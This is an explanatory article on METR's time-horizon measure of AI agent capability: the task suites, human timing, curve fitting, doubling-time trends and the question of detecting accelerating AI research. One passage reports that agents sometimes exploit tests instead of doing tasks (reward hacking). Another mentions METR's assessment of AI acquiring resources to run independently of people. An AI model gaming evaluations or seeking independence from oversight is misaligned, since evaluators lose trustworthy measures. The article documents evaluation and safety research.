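# METR's AI task time horizons as a running measure of accelerating progress

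## What a time horizon is and how it could reveal acceleration

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable AI systems and publishes the results. Beth Barnes co-founded it in 2023 to provide credible evaluations from outside the companies that build the systems, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). Donations fund most of its work, and it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model access. METR says it gathers evidence to give early warning, because a dangerous change in AI could unfold too quickly for people to respond once the danger is obvious.

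METR's best-known product is a graph that plots the length of task AI models can handle against the models' release dates. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated this length for leading models released since 2019 and found that it had doubled about every seven months. METR has kept testing new models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to November 2026.

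Many people now use the graph to judge how fast AI is progressing, and they expect it to show a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own development and capabilities rise much faster than before. Whether it could show one depends on what the plotted number measures and what can make the line bend.

### What the number measures

A language model on its own only produces text. To have it do tasks, METR places it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs its loop of actions. In the simplest scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used, the model writes one command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. METR tests the combination of model and scaffold, called an agent, so a better scaffold can raise the score without any change to the model.

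The tasks take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took about 9 minutes, and rewriting a tool that tests trading strategies so that it ran 30 times faster took 8 hours. METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, runs the agent several times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost exactly the same rate.

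The hours in a time horizon describe the difficulty of the task, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work unattended for two hours. METR explains this in the questions and answers on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its measurements. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes several times faster than a person would, partly because it takes fewer steps and often writes a program in one go. Working for a long time does not imply a long horizon either. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row has done a one-hour task a thousand times, because the problems could be split among a thousand workers. METR reserves the word "long" for work that is hard to split, such as debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

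A time horizon also depends on whose working time it measures. METR asks readers to picture a skilled new hire or freelance contractor with no prior knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. An eight-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that an employee who already knows the code could often finish in far less time.

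The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So a manager could not expect an even chance of success on any given two-hour job, because on many of them the kind of job determined the outcome. Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's first author, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that doubling the horizon does not double how much work people can delegate, since a more capable agent probably fails in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

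### Reading the slope

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of about 2 seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes, more than three thousand times longer. On an ordinary axis marked in hours, nearly every model before 2024 would lie flat along the bottom, so METR's analysis uses the logarithm of the horizon. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, so the distance from 1 hour to 2 is the same as the distance from 8 hours to 16. Steady exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, appears on this axis as a straight line, however large the numbers become.

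The interval is the doubling time, and two points on the line are enough to work it out:

doubling time = time elapsed ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

Suppose the frontier, meaning the longest horizon measured up to a given date, grows from 1 hour to 8 hours in 21 months. That is three doublings, so the doubling time is 7 months. If it instead grows from 1 hour to 64 hours in 21 months, that is six doublings, so the doubling time is 3.5 months and the line on a logarithmic graph is twice as steep. Acceleration here means a lasting fall in the doubling time, which appears on the graph as an upward bend. Growing from 1 hour to 8 in 21 months and then from 8 to 64 in the next 21 is not acceleration, because the doubling time is still 7 months, even though the second gain in hours is eight times as large.

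The bend can be a single kink, after which the line is straight again but steeper, or the line can keep curving upward. Suppose a horizon starts at one hour, first doubles in 7 months, and takes a tenth less time for each later doubling, so the second takes 6.3 months and the third about 5.7. These intervals never add up to more than 70 months, so the horizon would pass every finite value within that time. Early on, though, the series looks much like steady growth with a doubling every 7 months. After 21 months the horizon would be about 10.5 hours, compared with 8 under steady growth, and it would take about 30 months to reach twice the steady value.

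Differences in the trend's slope affect forecasts far more than errors in its height. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. If the true horizons were half as long as measured, that date would slip by 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years.

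### Why a takeoff would bend the line, and what else would

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, sets out the argument for expecting a bend in the trend. Capability grows with the computing power a company uses for training and with better algorithms, which get more from each unit of that power. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more of both. For years companies made up for this by hiring at a fairly steady rate and buying more chips, and progress kept a steady pace.

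AI that does research would add research labour much faster than hiring can. Better algorithms would arrive sooner, and each new model would be a better researcher that helps produce the next one sooner still. Each doubling of the time horizon on METR's graph would then take less time than the last. A one-off gain in labour would not sustain this, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Cotra points out that even keeping up a constant faster pace requires AI's contribution to keep growing, unless computing power also grows faster.

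The same reasoning implies that such a change would show up on the graph late and in weakened form. In Cotra's simplest model, labour and experimental computing power count equally, and labour must speed up fourfold to double the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms had supplied half of all progress and training compute the other half, total progress would then be only one and a half times as fast. If horizons keep pace with total progress, the fourfold speedup in labour would shorten a 7-month doubling time only to about 4.7 months.

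The trend in time horizons can also change for reasons other than AI contributing to AI research. Kwa and colleagues discussed several in 2025, before most of the later data existed. From 2024, developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning, rewarding models for finishing multi-step tasks, which may have steepened the trend. The gains may also have been one-time, with growth slowing again afterwards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, including METR's 50% horizon. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can steepen the trend without AI doing any of the research. A burst of spending on computing power could also steepen it, while Kwa and colleagues expected limits on further growth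 in compute to flatten it somewhat.

One cause of an upward curve is the way the horizon is defined. An AI that could do everything human experts can, on tasks of any length, would have an infinite horizon. If such a system is ever built, the trend line must curve upwards beforehand and finally go vertical, even if the underlying research advanced at a constant rate throughout. An upward curve at long horizons is therefore weaker evidence of self-improvement than it might seem.

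The test itself can also make progress appear to accelerate. Most of METR's longest tasks had no human baseline, meaning no record of how long people took to do them, so METR relied on estimates. In a note for METR, Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that if the estimates for long tasks are systematically off, METR could be misjudging how much the trend accelerated in 2025. Inflated estimates would lengthen the measured horizons of only the newest models, because only they are good enough to reach the long tasks, and this would make the recent part of the trend steeper.

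A falling doubling time is roughly what a takeoff should produce, but it isn't enough to identify one. Interpreting it also requires evidence of what developers changed and when. Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once frontier horizons reached tens of hours, which gives a rough marker for when to start worrying.

### The case for an outside series

AI companies know more about their own progress than any outsider, but they choose what to publish and have a commercial interest in how it looks. An independent body can test every company's models with a similar procedure and leave a record that others can check. The measurements have to start before progress accelerates, because acceleration is visible only by comparison with the steady trend that came earlier.

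In February 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared METR's graph with the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that Charles David Keeling began at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, in 1958. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, describe the comparison in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Keeling Curve showed that concentrations were rising fast and guided the world's climate strategy, and the horizon graph could do the same for AI risk. They write that the graph has already helped set off advocacy for slowing AI development, from Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and US senator Bernie Sanders among others.

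The comparison with atmospheric carbon dioxide is limited because a time horizon is a statistical estimate, while carbon dioxide concentration is a physical quantity whose unit has meant the same thing since 1958. METR has to choose the tasks, the people who set the task times, the scaffold and the shape of the curve, and changing any of these changes the number. The series can still be useful as a monitor, but it has to be timely, comparable over time, representative, and precise enough to show a bend in the trend, conditions that a gas analyser meets almost automatically.

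Timely results matter most when progress is accelerating, but acceleration also makes them harder to achieve. If METR publishes a result three months after a model's release and horizons double every 7 months, the frontier horizon will have grown by about a third by then. It will have grown by about 80% if horizons double every 3.5 months, and it will be eight times as long if they double every month.

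Time horizons from 2023 and 2026 are comparable only if they are measured on the same test. If a revised test raises every model's horizon by 30%, the whole trend line moves up but the growth rate stays the same. But if METR runs only the new models on the revised test and keeps the old results for earlier models, the jump between the two groups looks like acceleration.

For monitoring a takeoff, representative tasks are those that resemble AI research, because automating that research would drive the takeoff. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can grade. Kwa acknowledges in a note for METR that developers can train models on anything a program can grade, so scores on such tasks may overstate the models' ability to do real work.

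The growth rate of time horizons can be estimated more precisely than the time horizon of any single model. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises the estimates for all models, so much of the error cancels when they are compared. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240, which is precise enough to distinguish a 7-month doubling time from one of 3.5 months. That estimate used six years of models, however, and a takeoff would have to be detected in a much shorter period. For 2024–2025 alone, they had seven frontier models and said they had low confidence in the faster trend those models suggested.

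## How the first series was built, 2023 to March 2025

METR was testing AI agents on practical tasks before it had a way to plot the results over time. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes some of that early work. A success rate on a fixed set of tasks means little unless readers know how hard the tasks are, and it stops being informative once models fail or pass all of them. To track progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to o1 in 2024, METR needed a scale that could measure both.

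Kwa and colleagues explain why existing benchmarks could not provide a running measure of progress. Models reach the top of each new benchmark faster than the last, and a percentage on the old test has no fixed relation to a percentage on its harder replacement. Some benchmark builders also remove questions that the best current models can answer, as they did for HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. This filtering makes models look worse relative to people than an ordinary sample of questions would.

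METR's own results show the same difficulty. Its first suite combined SWAA, a set of software questions that take people seconds, with HCAST, whose tasks mostly take minutes or hours, and RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine learning projects. These are the average success rates of four models on each:

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 40% | 0% (assumed) | 0% (assumed) |
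| GPT-3 (2020) | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| o1 (2024) | 100% | 54% | 7% |

GPT-2 and GPT-3 get clearly different scores on SWAA, but GPT-4 and o1 are almost level. HCAST separates GPT-4 from o1, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 both score zero. These percentages can't be combined to show how far o1 is ahead of GPT-2. However, every task in the three sets takes a person a certain amount of time, so all the tasks can be placed on a single scale from one second to many hours. The researcher Richard Ngo had proposed a similar idea in 2023, rating AI systems by the length of time over which they could outperform most experts, but nobody had turned it into a measurement.

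METR first tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench alone. It found that horizons doubled about every six months, but the error bars were very wide because only two of the models dated from 2023. With only the 2024 models, the estimated doubling time fell to about three months. The estimate depended too heavily on the choice of years to be much use for forecasting, so METR wrote the SWAA questions to extend the record back to 2019.

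### Collecting the tasks

SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 tasks, each of which takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Each covers a single step of a developer's work, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password, deciding which team should look into an alert, or filling in a missing word of code. The writers drafted 71 tasks without running any model on them, to avoid biasing the result, and dropped those that more than one person got wrong.

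HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contributed 97 tasks, which take people from 1 minute to 30 hours. They cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and can all be done with text commands. METR tried to make the tasks realistic instead of as hard as possible, so that a professional with a few years' experience could do most of them. Many belong to families of similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes. METR keeps most of the tasks private to keep them out of the training data of the models it tests.

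RE-Bench added seven open-ended projects in machine learning engineering. In one, the agent has to recover as much performance as possible from a language model with a scrambled table of word representations. In another, it has to get GPT-3.5 to solve as many competition programming problems as possible. METR designed each project to take an expert about eight hours.

Before using a task, METR had at least one person complete it, to confirm that it could be done from the instructions. METR now lists the resulting suite of 170 tasks as Time Horizon 1.0, or TH1.

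The suite has few tasks between 15 seconds and 4 minutes long, because SWAA tasks cluster between 2 and 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take longer than 4 minutes. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 95% of SWAA tasks and 1% of HCAST tasks, so its horizon falls somewhere in that gap. The exact estimate therefore depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve.

### Timing people

METR hired contractors in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who averaged about five years' experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents while the system recorded their screens and audio, so that reviewers could catch cheating. METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than the other contractors. Across all three task sets, people made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

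Contractors on RE-Bench had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR rates every RE-Bench task at eight hours and counts an agent as successful if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The contractors could use AI tools, which may have made this threshold somewhat high. For the SWAA questions, METR timed its own employees in a purpose-built web app, because its usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, which can be longer than the task itself.

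When several people succeeded at a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times. For times of 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. The geometric mean also predicted the models' performance better, because human times on a task spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would have raised the task lengths by about 25%.

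Leaving out failed attempts was a more consequential choice. Only 286 of 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and METR ignored the time people spent on the rest. METR reasoned that people often failed for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as lacking the right expertise, getting bored or being interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged them to guess quickly or quit and move on to a task with better expected earnings. But if most people fail a task and only the quickest succeed, the average time of the successful ones makes the task look shorter than it is. A reviewer on the blog emptysqua.re objects that METR counts only the people who persisted and succeeded, but scores models on how often they succeed.

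Kwa and colleagues measured how large the mismatch could be by fitting the same curve to the contractors' attempts, as if the contractors were a model. People paid for up to eight hours per task should have a horizon of about eight hours, but the contractors' was about an hour and a half. The researchers think this is artificially low because so many failures came from the incentives, but they have less confidence in the ratings of long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. They expected those ratings to be too short, if anything, which would mean METR was underestimating how fast models improve.

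Twenty-one HCAST tasks had no usable human time, so researchers estimated their length from similar tasks and informal test runs. METR later calculated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The analysis also suggests that the longest task-length ratings are probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR had expected the opposite bias in its 2025 paper, and the finding supports Tom Cunningham's worry that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025.

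METR staff also watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task rated at ten minutes may therefore involve only a few minutes of actual work.

### Testing the agents

The paper covers 12 frontier models released from 2019 to 2025 and four others close to the frontier. Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Most models ran in the same simple scaffold, but METR used a different one for o1, which seemed to struggle with tools and with responding to feedback. In that scaffold, the model writes a plan and proposes six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model then scores the commands, and the scaffold runs the highest-scoring one. An engineer at METR spent two to three weeks adapting the setup to o1, and about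 as long on the first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR did little or no such work for the other models, so their measured horizons could be somewhat too short.

GPT-2 could not run in the scaffold because it could only read short texts. METR gave it a zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task because the far more capable GPT-3 scored zero on them too. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3, so METR tested the closest model still available and plotted it at GPT-3's release date.

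The time a task takes people predicted well whether a model would succeed at it. In the post announcing the result, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported that the best models then available almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than 4 minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about 4 hours.

### From success rates to a horizon

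METR first turns every attempt into a success or a failure. Some tasks give partial scores, and for these it sets a threshold meant to represent human performance. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task. METR estimates h and β separately for each agent by finding the values that make the agent's actual successes and failures most probable.

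The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It amounts to this:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

When a task takes exactly h, the fraction is 1 and so are the odds, which means a 50% chance. So h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply the curve falls. With β = 1, a task twice as long has half the odds. With a smaller β the odds shrink more slowly, and the agent's record is a mixture of failures on short tasks and successes on long ones. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

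p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8, the term in brackets is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. In 2025 METR reported a horizon for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) at 50% and 26 minutes at 80%, so 26 = 137 × 0.25^(1/β). Taking logarithms of both sides gives a β of about 0.83.

Those two numbers determine the rest of GPT-5's curve. Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−0.83), or about 0.56. The predicted chance of success is about 98% for a one-minute task and 26% for an eight-hour one, and the 20% horizon is about 12 hours. The formula also gives a 99% horizon of about 33 seconds, but METR does not publish horizons for success rates that high. Kwa estimates that measuring one properly would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could succeed on 99% of them,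 and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

The curve has only two parameters, so a model's results on long tasks also affect its estimated 80% horizon. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic axis, so GPT-5's 80% horizon is 5.3 times shorter than its 50% horizon and its 20% horizon is 5.3 times longer. If a new model does better on very long tasks and exactly as well on short ones, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at anything. The 80% horizon is therefore not an independent check on the 50% horizon, as Kwa points out, and the close agreement between their growth rates is less reassuring than it looks.

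The method resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to put questions and candidates on one scale. In item response theory, a question's difficulty depends on how many candidates answer it correctly, so a candidate's score can change depending on who else took the exam. METR instead bases difficulty on how long humans take to complete a task, and fits each agent separately. Adding a new model therefore does not change earlier horizons, which is useful for a running series.

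METR also weights the tasks so that a large family of similar tasks does not dominate. Each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single stand-alone task instead of 16 times. METR's code also contained a term that slightly flattened all the curves, until METR removed it in March 2026.

### How wide the error bars are

An agent's measured horizon depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. METR estimates how much using a bootstrap, which makes many artificial data sets out of the real one. For each data set, METR draws task families at random, putting each back after drawing it, so some families appear several times and others not at all. It draws tasks from each family and attempts from each task in the same way, then fits the curve again. METR repeats this 10,000 times, and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results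 is the confidence interval. It draws families first because an agent that can build one crossword can usually build another, and treating the two as independent evidence would make the interval too narrow.

According to METR, the intervals for single models have typically run from about half to about twice the estimate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Horizons double about every seven months at the long-run rate, so a single model's estimate is uncertain by about seven months of progress in either direction.

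Comparisons between models are more reliable, since their estimates share much of the error. Even so, Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. By that standard, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 18% lead over GPT-5 is weak evidence of improvement. The interval also leaves out some kinds of error, because the bootstrap resamples tasks and attempts but treats the human times as exact and assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape.

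### The seven-month trend

METR announced its result in March 2025, when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the leading model it had measured. Kwa and colleagues later published the paper at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, and the final version also includes o3, released in April 2025. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the frontier models' horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days, or 6.8 months, with a 95% interval of 5.5 to 7.9 months.

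GPT-2 and o3 alone give a rough estimate of the doubling time. Going from GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes takes 11.7 doublings. The models were released about 74 months apart, so the time horizon doubled every 6.3 months on average. That is a little faster than the fitted line's rate because o3 lies above the line.

The researchers took o3's position as a hint that progress may have sped up. A gap this large would have been unlikely if the model had followed the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and it persisted when they changed the scoring method. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, or 4.7 months. METR calculated in its announcement that AI would reach month-long tasks about two and a half years sooner if the 2024 and 2025 trend held. But the researchers had too few models to be sure, and recommended a formal test for a change of slope once there was more data. In the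 announcement, METR was confident only that horizons double between one and four times a year, or every 3 to 12 months, which includes both the steady trend and the faster one.

Kwa and colleagues also tested a linear trend, in which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes every year, and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Both fitted badly. The exponential had an R² of at least 0.96, meaning release date accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

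The researchers did not rule out every kind of acceleration. A double exponential, in which the doubling time itself shrinks steadily, looks like an ordinary exponential when the shrinkage is slow. They did not fit one because 12 models are too few to pin down the extra parameters, and the result would probably reflect accidents in the data. They gave a similar reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, since its early part also looks exponential. Up to spring 2025, the data favoured steady exponential growth over a fast run-up to infinity but gave little evidence about slow acceleration.

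### What happened when they changed the method

The measurement depends on many choices that other researchers could reasonably have made differently. To see which mattered, the researchers randomly varied the data 10,000 times for each source of error and recalculated when AI would reach a one-month horizon. They resampled the tasks, attempts and models, tried ten combinations of weights and curve-fitting settings, and multiplied each task's length by random noise drawn from the spread of human completion times. Most of the forecasts fell within a range of about two years, centred on mid-2029.

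The forecast is stable because even a tenfold error in every horizon would move its date by only about two years. Random errors in human times also largely average out, since the tasks range from seconds to hours. Kwa thinks it matters little whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

Scoring made more of a difference. If METR had given partial credit instead of counting only successes and failures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would have been nearly 2 hours, about twice the published figure. The researchers rejected this method because it is easier to get half marks on most tasks than to match a person on half of them. They also thought it would make the trend too steep, because partial scores are more common on longer tasks.

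Without the SWAA questions, which are the only evidence about the earliest models, the doubling time for 2023 to 2025 was 172 days. When extended backwards, this trend line matched the older models' results within the margin of error. This is a useful check because METR added SWAA after it had seen the later trend.

The researchers also tested whether progress was slower on messier work. They counted how many of 16 features that make real jobs harder, such as a limited resource, a novel situation or a mistake that cannot be undone, were present in each HCAST and RE-Bench task. The average task had 3.2 and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length would predict. But models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier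 ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. How far this would hold for work much messier than the tasks in the suite is unclear.

The check with the most surprising result used SWE-bench Verified, a standard test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. Its creators had already sorted the bugs by how long a fix should take, so METR could apply its method to published scores without running the models itself. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified also grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

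Much of the difference probably comes from the time labels. The people who labelled the bugs imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, whereas METR's contractors start each task without knowing it. When METR timed contractors on four bugs labelled as under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean was 33 minutes, while the label implies about 4 minutes. Two bugs labelled as 1 to 4 hours took between 2 and 3 hours, within the labelled range. Learning the code takes up a larger share of the time on short tasks than on long ones.

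Labels like these shorten the horizons of weak models, which succeed mainly on easy bugs, but barely change those of strong models. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o1, from the end of that year, had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes. Models therefore seemed to improve far faster on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks over the same period, and the contractors' timings suggest that much of the difference came from the labels.

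## The first readings of a faster trend, April to December 2025

After publishing the paper, METR kept adding models to its graph. METR dates its o3 entry to 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released the model and four weeks after METR announced the seven-month trend. METR added models on six more dates that year. By August it hosted the results on an interactive dashboard, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

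The table lists the five models that set a record, with the 50% horizons METR first published. The last column gives the doubling time from o3 to each later model, calculated only from the two models' horizons and release dates. Most of the models METR tested did not set a record. Claude Opus 4, for example, had a horizon of 80 minutes, a little shorter than o3's, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of 39 minutes.

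| Model | Developer | Released (2025) | 50% horizon | Doubling time since o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April | 1 h 32 min | – |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July | 1 h 50 min | 10.7 months |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August | 2 h 17 min | 6.5 months |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 19 November | 2 h 42 min | 8.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November | 4 h 49 min | 4.4 months |

METR has since re-estimated these models, and the final version of the 2025 paper already puts o3 at 110 minutes instead of 92. The error bars were much wider than the gaps between most of the models. GPT-5's interval ran from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so both include the estimates for o3 and Grok 4. Even Opus 4.5's interval, which extended past 20 hours, started at 1 hour 49 minutes, a minute below Grok 4's estimate.

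METR was still revising HCAST, so to help keep the points on its graph comparable, it ran o3 on the original version of the tasks as well as on the newer version it used for its report on the model. Other test conditions did change. For example, METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) on each attempt, the most it had allowed so far, though the model's performance improved little beyond 5 million.

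Scoring decisions mattered more. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, which evaluators call reward hacking, and METR counts clear cases as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven tasks that METR had found faulty would have raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Either change is larger than the model's 25-minute lead over GPT-5. But leaving out the faulty tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by 28%, so the comparison hardly changed.

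### Seven months or four

Based on the models in the table released up to 19 November, progress since o3 appears to have slowed to one doubling of the time horizon every 8.7 months. Adding one more model, released five days later, shortens the doubling time to 4.4 months.

The choice of first model matters just as much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out seven weeks before o3 and had a horizon of just under an hour. Measuring from Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of o3 shortens the doubling time up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 8.7 months to about 6, because the period then includes the jump to o3. Fits over longer periods also depend on where they begin. Kwa and colleagues' estimate of the doubling time fell from 207 days to 143 when they started from 2024 instead of 2019.

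Estimates of the faster doubling time varied. In *Timelines Forecast*, the model behind the AI 2027 scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) took a figure of 3.5 months since 2024 from an early version of METR's paper and noted that it came from few data points. The final version of the paper gave 143 days, or 4.7 months, and METR often spoke of a 4-month trend.

Developers turned heavily to reinforcement learning in 2024, which was a reason to start the fit that year. But people tend to notice a change of pace where the points happen to rise, and a fit that begins at such a rise will look faster partly by chance.

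Even with an agreed start date, the year was too short to settle the question. If two trends start from the same point in April 2025, one doubling every 7 months and the other every 4, they differ by a factor of 2^(t/4 − t/7) after t months. That factor reaches 2 after about 9.3 months, in late January 2026. A single model's error bars were a factor of two in each direction, so the trends would not have been one error bar apart until then. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon, for example, fell between the predictions of the 7-month and 4-month trends and within the 95% confidence interval of both.

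The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, calculated in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that models would reach a one-month horizon in 2030 on the long-term trend and in 2027 on the faster recent one.

METR had to allow for this uncertainty when it assessed the risk from OpenAI's next models. To set an upper limit on how capable they could be by April 2026 if the trend continued, it used a bootstrap to generate many plausible combinations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models, and extended each one forward. It also allowed for OpenAI having used a similar model internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projected time horizons was 13 hours 25 minutes.

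METR thought that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for AI to speed up AI researchers' work tenfold, or to acquire and defend the resources it would need to run independently of people. It therefore judged the risk from these two routes to be low. But it warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, and that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

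### A one-time step or a lasting change

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), published soon after GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. On those figures, horizons were growing about 50% faster than before. But Greenblatt argued that the data also seemed consistent with a one-time bump at o3, followed by growth closer to the historical rate. The table supports this reading up to August, since the doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 was 6.5 months, or 197 days.

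The 135-day figure also depends on how o3 is dated. Greenblatt used public release dates, which put o3 in 2025, but OpenAI had first shown a model of that name in December 2024. Counting o3 as a 2024 model would move the jump into that year and make progress in 2025 look much more ordinary.

Reinforcement learning could plausibly produce a jump like this, because the easy gains from a new technique come first. Greenblatt thought that returns might diminish if companies kept adding reinforcement learning to the same underlying model, and that nobody had yet scaled it up for long enough to know. Returns from the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, also seemed weaker than before.

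Greenblatt pushed back the forecast for when AI could fully automate AI research and development, even though horizons were growing faster than their historical rate. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had thought larger reinforcement learning runs might produce very fast progress, perhaps a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, although companies had by then completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Greenblatt lowered the probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

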